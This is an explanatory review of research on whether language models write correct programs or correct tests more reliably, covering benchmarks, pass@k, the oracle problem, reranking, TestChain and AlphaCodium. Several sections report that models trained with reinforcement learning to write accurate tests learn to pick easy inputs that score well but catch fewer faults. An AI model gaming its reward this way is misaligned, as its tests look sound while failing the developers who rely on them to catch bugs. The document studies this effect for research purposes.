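# Do language models write code more reliably than tests? Evidence from reranking and code verification

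## Programs, tests and how each is judged

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a working computer program from a description of a task. From the same description they can also write tests, which run the program on some input and compare the result with the right answer. Many systems now use one model to write both a program and its tests, then keep or discard the program depending on the test results. How much to trust this procedure depends on how reliable the programs and the tests are, and it is not obvious which a model gets right more often.

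### When a program meets a test

Take a small task: return `True` if every number in a list is below a threshold, and `False` otherwise. A program for it, in the language Python, might read:

```python
def below_threshold(l, t):
    for e in l:
        if e >= t:
            return False
    return True
```

A *test case* is an input to the program together with the *expected output*, the output the program should return for that input. For example, the list `[1, 5]` with the threshold `5` has the expected output `False`, since 5 is not below 5. All the test cases for one problem make up its *test suite*.

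Now change `>=` to `>`. The program is wrong, though only in one situation: it accepts a list that contains a number equal to the threshold. A test can go wrong at the same spot, if whoever writes it overlooks the equal case and puts down `True`. For the input `[1, 5]` and the threshold `5`, there are four possible meetings:

| | Right test (expected output `False`) | Wrong test (expected output `True`) |
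|---|---|---|
| **Right program** (`>=`) | Pass | Fail, although the program is fine |
| **Wrong program** (`>`) | Fail, which exposes the mistake | Pass, because program and test share the mistake |

The results in the bottom row can change with other inputs. The wrong program passes a right test whenever the input doesn't trigger the mistake, as with `[1, 2]`. It fails a wrong test whenever its output differs from the wrong one in the test, for instance if someone wrote `True` as the expected output for `[1, 20]`.

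So a failure proves only that the program or the test is wrong, or both. A pass proves even less. It rules out a right program with a wrong test, and leaves open that the program is wrong. (This assumes that each input has exactly one right answer, which is true of most problems in this literature.)

The mix-up over `>` and `>=` is a real case from *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), in which an early OpenAI model wrote many programs and many tests for this task. A group of programs with the boundary mistake passed 226 of the tests, while the correct programs passed 218. At least eight of those 226 tests must have had a wrong expected output, because the correct programs failed them. Choosing the program that passed the most tests would have meant choosing a wrong one.

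Tests can be misjudged in the same way. Developers keep *regression tests* to notice when later changes break something. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that studies of generated tests typically measure whether the tests pass and how much of the code they run. If faulty code produces a wrong output and a test expects that same output, the test does well on both measures.

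### How researchers score programs

To measure one side, researchers have to fix the other side with something they trust. For programs, that is normally a set of tests that people wrote and that the model does not see. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. Three collections of problems, or *benchmarks*, come up again and again:

- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
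- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers with three tests each, which the original prompts show to the model, so that there they are not hidden at all.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects problems from programming contests along with their dates, so that researchers can try a model only on problems newer than its training data.

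The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems solved when the model submits one program per problem. Its relative *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* programs is correct. Drawing *k* programs once and looking would give a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated a larger number *n* (they used 200), counted the correct ones, *c*, and computed for each problem

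pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of *k* programs contains only wrong ones. Suppose a model writes five programs and two are correct. There are ten ways to draw two of the five, and three of them contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut is to take the 40% success rate and work out the chance of failing twice in a row, which gives 0.64. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their formula remains in use: *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for writing code in several programming languages, applies it with hidden tests in the same way.

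A score of this kind can be no more reliable than the hidden tests behind it. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval to about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because the new tests caught wrong programs that the original tests had passed.

### How researchers score tests

Researchers judge generated tests against a *reference solution*, a program they accept as correct. *Test accuracy* is the share of generated test cases that the reference solution passes. In *The Program Testing Ability of Large Language Models for Code*, Xiong, Guo and Chen (2023) prompted each model for three tests at a time, calculated the test accuracy of each attempt, and averaged it over all attempts and problems. They also removed duplicates, since a model can repeat one correct test and each copy would otherwise count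 as correct.

Some reference solutions are wrong. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. A date-checking solution lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999, so a model would have lost a point for writing a correct test for that date. Xiong and colleagues used the repaired solutions, so their figures are more reliable than those from the original set.

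A useful test must be strong as well as accurate. *Test strength* is how often a correct test makes a wrong program fail. The test case `[1, 2]`, threshold `5`, expected output `True` is correct, but its strength is close to zero because the version with `>` passes it, and so would a program that always returned `True`.

Benchmarks have also contained such weak tests. One HumanEval problem asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted them and then, in its last line, converted them to a Python set, which does not keep the order. The program passed every original test, but Liu and colleagues showed the error with a new input in which both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

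Researchers measure the strength of a test suite in several ways. *Coverage*, the share of the code that the suite runs, is the easiest to compute and the least informative. Two test cases, `[1, 2]` and `[1, 20]` with the threshold `5`, run every line of the faulty `below_threshold` and still miss its fault. *Mutation testing* measures strength more directly. Researchers plant small faults in a correct program, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, and count how many of the altered programs fail the tests.

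A third way is to collect wrong programs that people wrote. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, did this with contest submissions, and counted a wrong program as caught if it failed at least one valid test. A test was valid only if eight correct programs all passed it. The share of wrong programs caught depends heavily on which ones go into the pool, because most wrong submissions fail in the same few obvious ways. On a sample of 100 problems, one method of generating tests caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full pool, but just over half when Luo and colleagues kept only programs that failed in different ways.

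Their results also show that a more accurate set of tests can catch fewer wrong programs. When the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote inputs and expected outputs directly, 37.9% of its tests were valid, and they caught 17.0% of the wrong programs. When it wrote code to produce the inputs, plus a slow but simple program to work out the answers, only 28.2% of the tests were valid, but they caught 29.2% of the wrong programs. A large number of easy tests can raise the share of valid tests without raising the share of wrong programs caught, so a study that reports only test accuracy has not shown that its tests are useful.

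### The oracle problem

A test case consists of an input and its expected output, and the input is easier to produce. For `below_threshold`, the input is a list and a number, and a random generator can produce a million such pairs in seconds. Finding the correct output for each pair requires doing the task, so a program that reliably supplied those outputs would already be a correct solution.

Software engineers call the difficulty of checking a program's output the *oracle problem*. An oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. The problem is much older than language models. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues noted that nearly four decades of research had brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that none of these dealt with checking the outputs. In most industrial testing, they wrote, a person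 still did the checking.

Language models also seem to get expected outputs wrong more often than inputs. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests from problem descriptions, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. On HumanEval, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had a bad input. On LiveCodeBench, the split was 80% to 20%. These are shares of the incorrect tests, so they do not show how many tests were incorrect overall. LiveCodeBench also has a separate task for the harder part, in which the model is given the problem and an input and has to state only the output.

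Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, use newer models and make the same distinction between triggering and detecting a fault. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program return something different from the correct program. It *detects* the fault if the faulty program's output also differs from the test's expected output. A test with the input `[1, 5]` and threshold `5` triggers the fault in `below_threshold`, but doesn't detect it if the expected output is `True`.

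Hamidi and colleagues gathered 6,066 faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on how the suites were assembled, model-written tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average, but detected only 1 to 2%. Those detection rates are probably too low as a general estimate, because the researchers deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to catch and the model could see the faulty program when it wrote its tests. Hiding the program raised detection, in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Still, the test inputs often triggered a fault that the expected outputs failed to detect.

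Other work supports this. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), three open models wrote 50 tests for each of a large set of contest problems. Few of the tests were correct when checked against trusted answers, and the models' own programs passed them easily. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still lists producing correct expected outputs as one of the field's central challenges.

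### Why anyone would use unreliable tests

Generated tests are an unreliable oracle, but they are still worth using because models often write a correct program among several candidates and no one can tell which one it is.

Figures from 2021 and 2022 for Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code, show how much more often a model solves a problem when it can make many attempts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Codex model code-cushman-001 solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.4% of problems. To reach that second figure, a user would have to pick a correct program whenever there was one, which would require the hidden tests. Someone who asks a model for a program in ordinary work does not have them.

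The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for tests when choosing among programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. When they generated 100 programs per problem and picked the one to which the model had given the highest average probability, they solved 44.5%. Choosing with the hidden tests would have solved 77.5%.

*Reranking* means sampling several programs, scoring them, and submitting the one with the best score. CodeT scores programs using tests that the same model writes, while LEVER trains a separate model to judge them. The Codex results are out of date. GPT-4 had already reached 88.4% on HumanEval with a single program per problem in 2023, which leaves selection methods little to gain on that benchmark. Selection is still needed on harder problems, where a single attempt fails but one of many succeeds.

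Whether a model's own tests are suitable for making that choice depends on which the model gets right more often, the program or the test, why this is so, and what it implies for using one to check the other.

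## The case that code is more reliable than tests

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) state this view most plainly in *Learning to Solve and Verify*. They hold that a model's skill at writing tests "significantly lags" its skill at writing programs.

Good human-written programs are running short as training material, so researchers would like to train a model on programs it wrote itself. But the mistakes in those programs build up from one round of training to the next. The model's own tests could filter out the bad programs, but only if the tests are good enough.

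### One model, both tasks

Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, write both programs and tests for the easy Python tasks of MBPP. They ran the model's programs against MBPP's own tests, and MBPP's reference solutions against the model's tests. They scored the results in two ways. Under the strict score, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, and a test suite only if the reference solution passes every test in it. The lenient score is the share of test cases passed on each problem, averaged over all problems.

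| What Llama 3.1 8B wrote | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Tests | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Tests, with step-by-step reasoning | 19.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests, with majority voting | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Tests, with both | 31.4% | 47.6% |

On the strict count, the model wrote a correct program about twice as often as a correct test suite. On the lenient count, the gap shrank to 6.6 points. The figures imply that a wrong program passed only about 9% of its tests on average, so lenient counting raised the score for programs only slightly. In faulty test suites, about 23% of the tests were right on average.

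The lower rows show two ways of improving the tests. With step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the expected output. With majority voting, it answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the expected output. Reasoning alone added one point to the strict score and voting alone added about six, but together they added almost 13. This is probably because correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time while mistakes differ, so voting helps more when the model reasons first.

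Even then, the test suites scored lower than the programs on the strict count. They scored higher on the lenient one, but the model had several tries at each expected output and only one at each program. The improved tests were also still too poor to use, since the score fell when Lin and colleagues used them to choose among programs.

This result comes from one small model on one easy benchmark. However, the set-up does not seem to have favoured code, because the prompt left out the tests that MBPP's original prompts include, and the programs might well have scored higher with them.

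### Stronger models

In a newer comparison, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the programs and tests that several models wrote on five benchmarks. The most recent model was Qwen3-4B, a small *reasoning model* (one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers).

| Benchmark | Correct programs | Correct test cases |
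|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.5% | 50.9% |
| LiveBench | 72.5% | 36.8% |
| CodeContests | 53.0% | 43.6% |
| CodeForces | 28.8% | 54.1% |

Code leads on four of the five, and by a wide margin on two. In one respect this is better evidence than the Llama result, because the tests were held to an easier standard. The right-hand column counts single test cases, which need only one correct expected output to succeed, while a program has to pass every hidden test.

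The pattern is less clear for the older models in the same comparison. Across the seven models that Wang and colleagues had not trained themselves, including Qwen3-4B, code scored higher than tests in 16 of 35 pairings of model and benchmark. It never did so on CodeForces, where every model wrote its worst programs. Some tests also failed because the researchers' software could not read their format. For Qwen2.5-7B, this happened with 9% of the tests and 0.08% of the programs.

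Tests remain difficult for much larger models too. *XREPOTEST* (2026) measures how well models write tests for whole software projects in several programming languages, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have many of its highest scores. Their tests fail mostly because of incorrect set-up and incorrect expected outputs. But the benchmark does not score programs written by the same models, so it is evidence that tests are still hard, not that they are harder than code.

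### Working out the answer without a computer

Why would a model that can write a program fail to write a test for it? The main explanation is that a program's author doesn't have to calculate anything. Take a task from Lin and colleagues: given a number of seconds, return the number of whole minutes. One line of Python is enough:

```python
def minutes_in(seconds):
    return seconds // 60
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. A model can write this code without knowing the answer for any particular number of seconds, because the machine does the division later. To write a test, the model has to choose a number of seconds and supply the answer itself.

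One of the model's tests had the input `3660 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 1`. The sum is 3901 seconds, or 65 minutes and one second, so the expected output should be 65. The model wrote 5 after one round of training, 61 after two, and 65 only after three.

The wrong answers look like shortcuts, since there are five terms before the final 1, and 3660 seconds alone is 61 minutes. A second test, with the input `3660 + 60 + 60 + 1`, fits the same pattern. The model first wrote 3, then 61, and finally the correct 63. Lin and colleagues picked these tests to illustrate progress, so the examples show how such errors can arise but not how common they are.

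The handicap should grow with the amount of calculation. A loop that runs a thousand times can be written in two or three lines, but predicting its result by reasoning means working through a thousand steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would reach the right answer about 90% of the time after 100 steps, but only about 37% after 1,000.

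*DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, find expected outputs for 76 LiveCodeBench problems in two ways. In the first, the model wrote a program and a computer ran it. In the second, the model wrote *pseudocode*, an outline of a program in ordinary language, and worked through it by reasoning alone.

Even on problems where the model wrote a correct program, it got the right output only 86.7% of the time when it worked through the pseudocode itself. Some of the errors may have come from bad pseudocode rather than bad calculation. Reasoning often did better than running the program on calculations of up to about 100 executed lines of code. On longer calculations it became less accurate, and running the program was more reliable.

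When the model's program was wrong, the order reversed. Running the program gave the right output 39.4% of the time, while reasoning gave it 53.9% of the time. A computer runs a faulty program as written. The result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, because the model could sometimes reason to the right output for a problem it had failed to program.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) combine this with the oracle problem in *ATGen*. In their view, a test writer has to understand the task as well as the programmer does and also do the calculation.

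A test writer can make the job easier by choosing inputs with easy answers, but this weakens the tests. Li and colleagues found this when they used *reinforcement learning* to train a model to write tests for faulty programs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

One version rewarded correct expected outputs and also rewarded any input that could expose a fault, whether or not the output was correct. In that version, 62.6% of the inputs could expose a fault, but only 44.7% of the expected outputs were correct. Another version rewarded only tests that had a correct output and exposed a fault. The share of fault-exposing inputs fell to 47.5%, and the share of correct outputs rose to 67.7%. Inputs that expose faults are often unusual cases, and their correct outputs are harder to predict.

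### Giving the test writer a computer

If calculation is the obstacle, a model that can run code while it writes tests should make fewer mistakes. Li and Yuan (2024) tried this in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, with models that are long out of date.

They first measured four models without any help on HumanEval and on LeetCode-hard, a set of 39 difficult problems from a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions because models tend to copy them and present them as new tests. They kept at most five tests per problem. The table gives the test accuracy when the prompt included one example of how to write tests.

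| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode-hard |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 41.1% | 12.3% |
| CodeLlama | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.6% | 58.0% |

Accuracy fell by 27 points or more for every model, but coverage did not fall in the same way. GPT-4's tests ran 77% of the lines in the HumanEval solutions and 88% in the LeetCode-hard solutions, and GPT-3.5's coverage hardly changed. By far the most common fault in the incorrect tests was an expected output that differed from the reference solution's. Crashes and time-outs were rare. Li and Yuan concluded that the bottleneck for the stronger models was wrong outputs, not poor coverage. High coverage doesn't prove that the tests were good in other ways, though.

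Both tests and programs get worse on harder problems, but Li and Yuan did not report how many of the 39 problems the same models could solve. The table therefore cannot show that tests get worse faster than programs.

Their remedy, TestChain, divides the work between two *agents*, which here means two copies of the same model with different instructions. It runs as follows:

1. The Designer agent reads the problem and writes a varied set of inputs, some ordinary and some extreme. It does not write any expected outputs.
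2. The Calculator agent receives one of those inputs. It writes down a thought about what to do next and a short piece of Python.
3. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, executes that piece and returns the result. Variables from earlier pieces remain available.
4. The Calculator agent repeats this until it can write the complete test. After five rounds without one, it must write the test anyway.
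5. The process starts again from step 2 with the next input.

In one of their examples, the task is to determine whether a list can be sorted by moving its last element to the front any number of times. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, the Calculator agent first wrote code to check whether the list was already sorted, and it was not. It then wrote a loop that repeated the move and compared each result with the sorted list. The interpreter returned `True`, which became the expected output.

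On LeetCode-hard, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 57.95% (113 of 195 tests correct) to 71.79% (140 correct). Li and Yuan also ran the two agents without Python, which reached 61.54% (120 correct). Separating inputs from outputs therefore gained seven correct tests, few enough to be chance, and adding the Python interpreter gained another 20.

This is good support for the calculation explanation, with two qualifications. First, 55 tests were still wrong, so calculation was not the only problem. A model that misreads the task will write code for the wrong task. Second, TestChain improved the tests by having the model write code, which on this view is the skill the model is better at. In the example above, the agent's loop is nearly a solution to the whole problem.

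The benefit also varies by model. Han and colleagues compared TestChain with plain prediction of the output on their 76 problems, using majority voting for both. Running code raised Llama 3.1 8B from 34.0% to 46.3% and Llama 3.1 70B from 64.5% to 71.5%. GPT-4-Turbo rose only from 72.4% to 74.3%, and Mistral-Large fell from 59.2% to 55.7%.

Researchers were still working around the oracle problem in 2026. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) takes the problem as its starting point, while *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids it. In ACE, the model writes test inputs without expected outputs, and a program fails if it crashes or does not finish. A program that finishes but returns a wrong answer therefore passes.

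### Too little practice at writing tests

The second explanation is that models see many programs in training but far fewer good tests, so they have less practice at writing tests. In their introduction, Lin and colleagues give this as the main cause of the gap and point to *fine-tuning*, the later stage of training on selected examples. They are more cautious when they discuss their results, saying that a shortage of test data in *pre-training*, the long first stage on huge amounts of text, "may be" why training improved tests more than code. They did not measure the amount of test data in either stage.

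*Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026) treats training data as the main influence on how well a model writes tests. It criticizes the existing data because tests collected from public projects come without any reasoning to learn from, and reasoning supplied by another model isn't guaranteed to be correct.

*TREAT* (2025), a broad evaluation of coding models, reports that tests written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often contained a new copy of the function they were meant to check, or needlessly replaced parts of the surrounding software with stand-ins. It attributes this to a probable lack of test writing in the model's training, but that is a guess based on the model's output, since Google's training data are not public.

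Training experiments provide firmer evidence, because if models write tests poorly for lack of practice, training should help. Li and colleagues prompted models to write tests for contest problems, showing them a faulty program each time. GPT-4-turbo got 41.2% of the expected outputs right, GPT-4o 34.0%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 26.6%. After reinforcement learning on test writing, Qwen2.5-7B got about 74% right, far more than the larger models, which had not had this training.

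Wang and colleagues found that models have to practice writing tests to get better at it. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code alone, its tests did not become more accurate. When they trained models on both tasks together, tests improved much more than code. After 50 training steps, Qwen3-4B's share of correct tests on LiveBench rose from 36.8% to 84.6%, while its programs improved by about two points.

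Such a quick improvement suggests that the model could already do many of the calculations but had not learned to choose inputs it could handle or to check its work. Difficulty with calculation probably explains less of the gap in reasoning models than it did in GPT-4 in 2024.

None of this shows that scarce data caused the gap. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in how many tests they saw, which neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did. One of Li and colleagues' results suggests otherwise. UTGen, an earlier model of the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to write tests from a fixed set of examples, but it got only 31.8% of its expected outputs right. If a shortage of examples were the main problem, supplying examples should have helped more than that. The gains seem to have come from having the model write tests many times and rewarding it whenever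 the expected output was right.

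## The case that tests are easier to get right

Xiong and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023. They compared 11 models on HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval with repaired solutions, and every model wrote correct tests more often than correct programs.

### Eleven models, three tests at a time

Each test in this experiment was an *assertion*, a line of Python that checks whether a function returns the expected output for one input. For the task of checking whether a word contains a second word or any rotation of it, an assertion might be `assert cycpattern_check("abcd", "cdab") == True`. The models wrote three assertions per attempt and made 100 attempts per problem. Xiong and colleagues removed the example tests from the task descriptions because those tests would have given hints.

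They also varied the code that the prompt showed along with the description:

- only a placeholder where the program would go
- a program that the same model had written
- a program by one of four small models
- the reference solution

The placeholder setting is the closest to a fair comparison, because the model works only from the description, as it does when it writes a program. Of the six models in the table, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were not among the original 11. Their results come from the version that Xiong and colleagues published in 2024.

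| Model | Correct programs (pass@1) | Correct tests, no code shown |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | 6.99% | 25.19% |
| StarCoder 15B | 27.90% | 50.58% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 46.23% | 49.89% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.70% | 66.28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.20% | 65.31% |
| GPT-4o | 76.50% | 73.47% |

StarCoder's tests score almost 23 points higher than its programs. For the next three models, the tests score higher by less than five points, and GPT-4o's programs score higher than its tests. The large gaps therefore occur in models that could hardly program, and may be partly due to luck. If a task's answer is `True` or `False`, a model that guesses gets about half its tests right, but a program that guesses will almost never pass a full set of hidden tests.

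Including code in the prompt changed test accuracy considerably. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 59.24% with a small model's program, 71.03% with the reference solution and 72.45% with its own program. GPT-4o scored 86.94% with its own program, so its tests were again more accurate than its programs. Xiong and colleagues liken writing the program first to step-by-step reasoning, since the model has already worked on the task once. But a test written that way is no longer an independent check on the program, because it is more likely to be wrong if the program is wrong.

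On MBPP, too, models did not always score higher on tests than on programs. Of the four small models for which Xiong and colleagues give both scores, InCoder and CodeGen2 did better on tests, while the other two did slightly better on programs. SantaCoder's 2023 figures are 29.42% for programs and 26.53% for tests.

Models that wrote better programs generally wrote better tests too. Xiong and colleagues plot this relationship without reporting a coefficient, but their figures for the 11 models, with the reference solution in the prompt, give a correlation of about 0.89. A high correlation is expected because the models range from very weak to fairly strong, and it doesn't show whether any one model is better at writing programs or tests.

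Within each attempt, the first assertion was usually the most accurate. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models start with the assertions they are most confident about.

### One answer instead of all of them

The main argument that tests are easier to get right is that a test requires the correct output for only one input, which the model can choose, while a program has to be correct for every input.

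In the `below_threshold` example, a model might be unsure whether a number equal to the threshold counts as below it. It can still write correct tests for `[1, 2]` and `[1, 20]` with the threshold `5`, because neither list contains 5. To write the program, though, it has to choose between `>` and `>=`.

The argument would explain why the third assertion is worse than the first, since the obvious inputs run out. It might also explain why tests were always more accurate than programs on CodeForces in Wang and colleagues' comparison, because even a very hard contest problem can have an easy answer when the input is tiny. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, got 20.7% of its tests right and 7.3% of its programs.

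But Li and colleagues' training runs showed that easy inputs tend to make weak tests. Xiong and colleagues had already noticed this when they looked into an exception to their correlation, in which SantaCoder wrote better programs than another small model, CodeT5+, but less accurate tests. For a problem that asks for the product of certain digits of a positive whole number *n*, CodeT5+ tended to choose small inputs such as n = 2, while SantaCoder chose longer ones such as n = 12358.

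A test with n = 2 is easy to get right because there is almost nothing to work out, but a program that added the digits instead of multiplying them would pass it. That program would fail a test with n = 12358, but to work out the expected output, the model has to pick the right digits out of five and multiply them correctly.

To check that the inputs had caused SantaCoder's disadvantage, Xiong and colleagues had it supply the outputs for CodeT5+'s inputs. SantaCoder got 41.67% right, slightly more than CodeT5+'s 40.34%, so the disadvantage had disappeared.

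Not all the tests in the main comparison were as trivial as n = 2. The tests GPT-3.5-turbo wrote without seeing any code had 74% coverage, compared with 80% for HumanEval's human-written tests. However, coverage is a weak measure of how well tests catch bugs, and Xiong and colleagues did not run the tests against a collection of wrong programs.

### Swapping the inputs

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough version of the same check in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write five tests at a time for contest problems. They rewarded one version only for correct tests, and gave a second version the same reward plus extra for tests that caught faulty programs. They trained each version three times and averaged the results.

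On 142 problems, the first version had higher test accuracy than the second, 47.0% against 45.6%. But its test inputs, if paired with correct outputs, would have caught fewer of the faulty programs, 21.6% compared with 23.6% for the second version and 24.1% for the model before training.

Liang and colleagues then took 64 of the training problems, kept only the inputs, and had each version fill in the outputs for both sets.

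| Who chose the inputs | Correct outputs, first version | Correct outputs, second version |
|---|---|---|
| First version (rewarded for correctness) | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| Second version (also rewarded for catching faults) | 59.6% | 59.2% |

Both versions did better on the first version's inputs. When Liang and colleagues compared the two on identical inputs, the second version was slightly more accurate. The first version had learned to produce easier inputs and was no better than the second at working out answers.

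These differences are only a few points, but they can be much larger for the most useful inputs. A third version was rewarded for any input that could expose faulty programs, even if it gave the wrong output. Across its three runs, it wrote 27 inputs that could each expose more than half of the faulty programs for their problem, and it gave the correct output for three of those inputs.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced UTGen, reports a similar conflict in models without special training. In one example, a function should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) after a given number, but the faulty version works only for multiples of 10. It correctly returns 121 for the input 120, so exposing the fault takes an input such as 123, for which the correct output is 131.

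The study used 170 faulty programs that passed at least half of their tests. Each model wrote some tests from the description alone and others with the faulty program in the prompt and an instruction to break it.

| Model and prompt | Input triggers the fault | Output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description alone | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
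| GPT-4o, description alone | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to break the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

The small model chose better inputs but gave correct outputs less often. These effects roughly cancelled out, so it wrote few additional useful tests. The faulty program may also have misled it, which Liang and colleagues' swap avoids. GPT-4o found harder inputs without losing accuracy.

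Strong models may not need easy inputs to write accurate tests. Liang and colleagues also tried a model labelled GPT-5.6, though they reached it through another company's service and could not confirm which model it was. It got 76.2% of its tests right. Its inputs could have exposed 40.2% of the faulty programs, and its complete tests caught 38.6%, so wrong outputs lowered the detection rate by only 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that accurate tests can also be useful, but it doesn't show that tests are easier to write than programs, because Liang and colleagues did not have the same model solve the problems.

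### AlphaCodium and its test anchors

The company CodiumAI used the easy-input argument in AlphaCodium, its system for solving contest problems. In *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) write that "generating additional useful tests is easier than generating a correct code solution". They argue that adding a few tests takes an understanding of the problem and some basic reasoning, while writing a correct program amounts to solving every possible test.

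The tests are "additional" because contest problems come with a few correct public tests, which the model reads first. Ridnik and colleagues present the claim as an observation and give no accuracy figures for the generated tests. They also say that some of these tests will quite often be "plain wrong". Their claim that a model can write some helpful tests for a problem it can't yet solve could be true even if test accuracy is low.

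AlphaCodium works as follows:

1. The model describes the problem in bullet points and explains why each public test has the output it has.
2. It outlines two or three possible solutions in words and ranks them.
3. It writes six to eight more tests, aiming at cases that the public tests leave out. It then writes them all out again and corrects any outputs it now thinks are wrong.
4. It turns one of the outlined solutions into a program and runs it on some of the tests. If the program fails, the model tries again, up to a limit, and carries on with the best attempt.
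5. It runs the program on the public tests and repairs it after each failure.
6. It does the same with the tests it wrote itself.

In the last step, when the program fails one of the model's own tests, either could be wrong. Ridnik and colleagues found that asking the model which one was at fault often gave bad answers, so they used *test anchors*, which are the public and generated tests that the program has already passed. When the program fails a generated test, their method assumes that the program is wrong and has the model change it, but the new version must still pass every anchor.

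Suppose a correct `below_threshold` has passed a public test with the input `[1, 5]`, the threshold `5` and the output `False`. This test is now an anchor, which means any later version of the code must still pass it. The model then writes a wrong test that expects `True` for `[2, 5]` and the same threshold. The natural way to pass the wrong test is to change `>=` to `>`, but the function would then return `True` for `[1, 5]` and fail the anchor.

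The protection is incomplete. Without an anchor for the equal case, the change would be accepted. And if the program already had the mistake, it would pass the wrong test, which would then become an anchor and block the correct repair.

AlphaCodium helped GPT-4 solve more problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. The share solved within five submissions rose from 19% to 44% on the 107 validation problems and from 12% to 29% on the 165 test problems. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-33B also improved on both sets.

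These were large gains at the time, but they are weak evidence about tests. The baseline was a single prompt, so the gains also reflect everything else in the system, such as planning and repairs on public tests. AlphaCodium also called the model 15 to 20 times per submission. The models are long out of date, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Is checking easier than producing?

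This case draws on a more general idea, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) calls this the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because training works best when a computer can score many attempts quickly and accurately.

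Wei's claim about code assumes that good tests already exist, so it doesn't show that tests are easier to get right than programs. He writes that reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but that checking is quick if you already have tests with ample coverage, as the practice website LeetCode does. He also lists low noise among the conditions for easy training, meaning that the result of the check must closely follow the quality of the answer.

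The rules of a sudoku are enough to check a solution, but a programming task usually comes with only a description and at most a few examples, and someone has to produce the remaining expected outputs. When a model does this, each output is another answer that could be wrong. Running a program on a test is easy, but the result is unreliable if the test's expected output is unreliable.

Writing an expected output is closer to another of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers. That often takes as much work as adding them, so there is little or no asymmetry between solving and verifying. The same is true of the output of a long calculation, unless something about the task makes a right answer easy to recognize.

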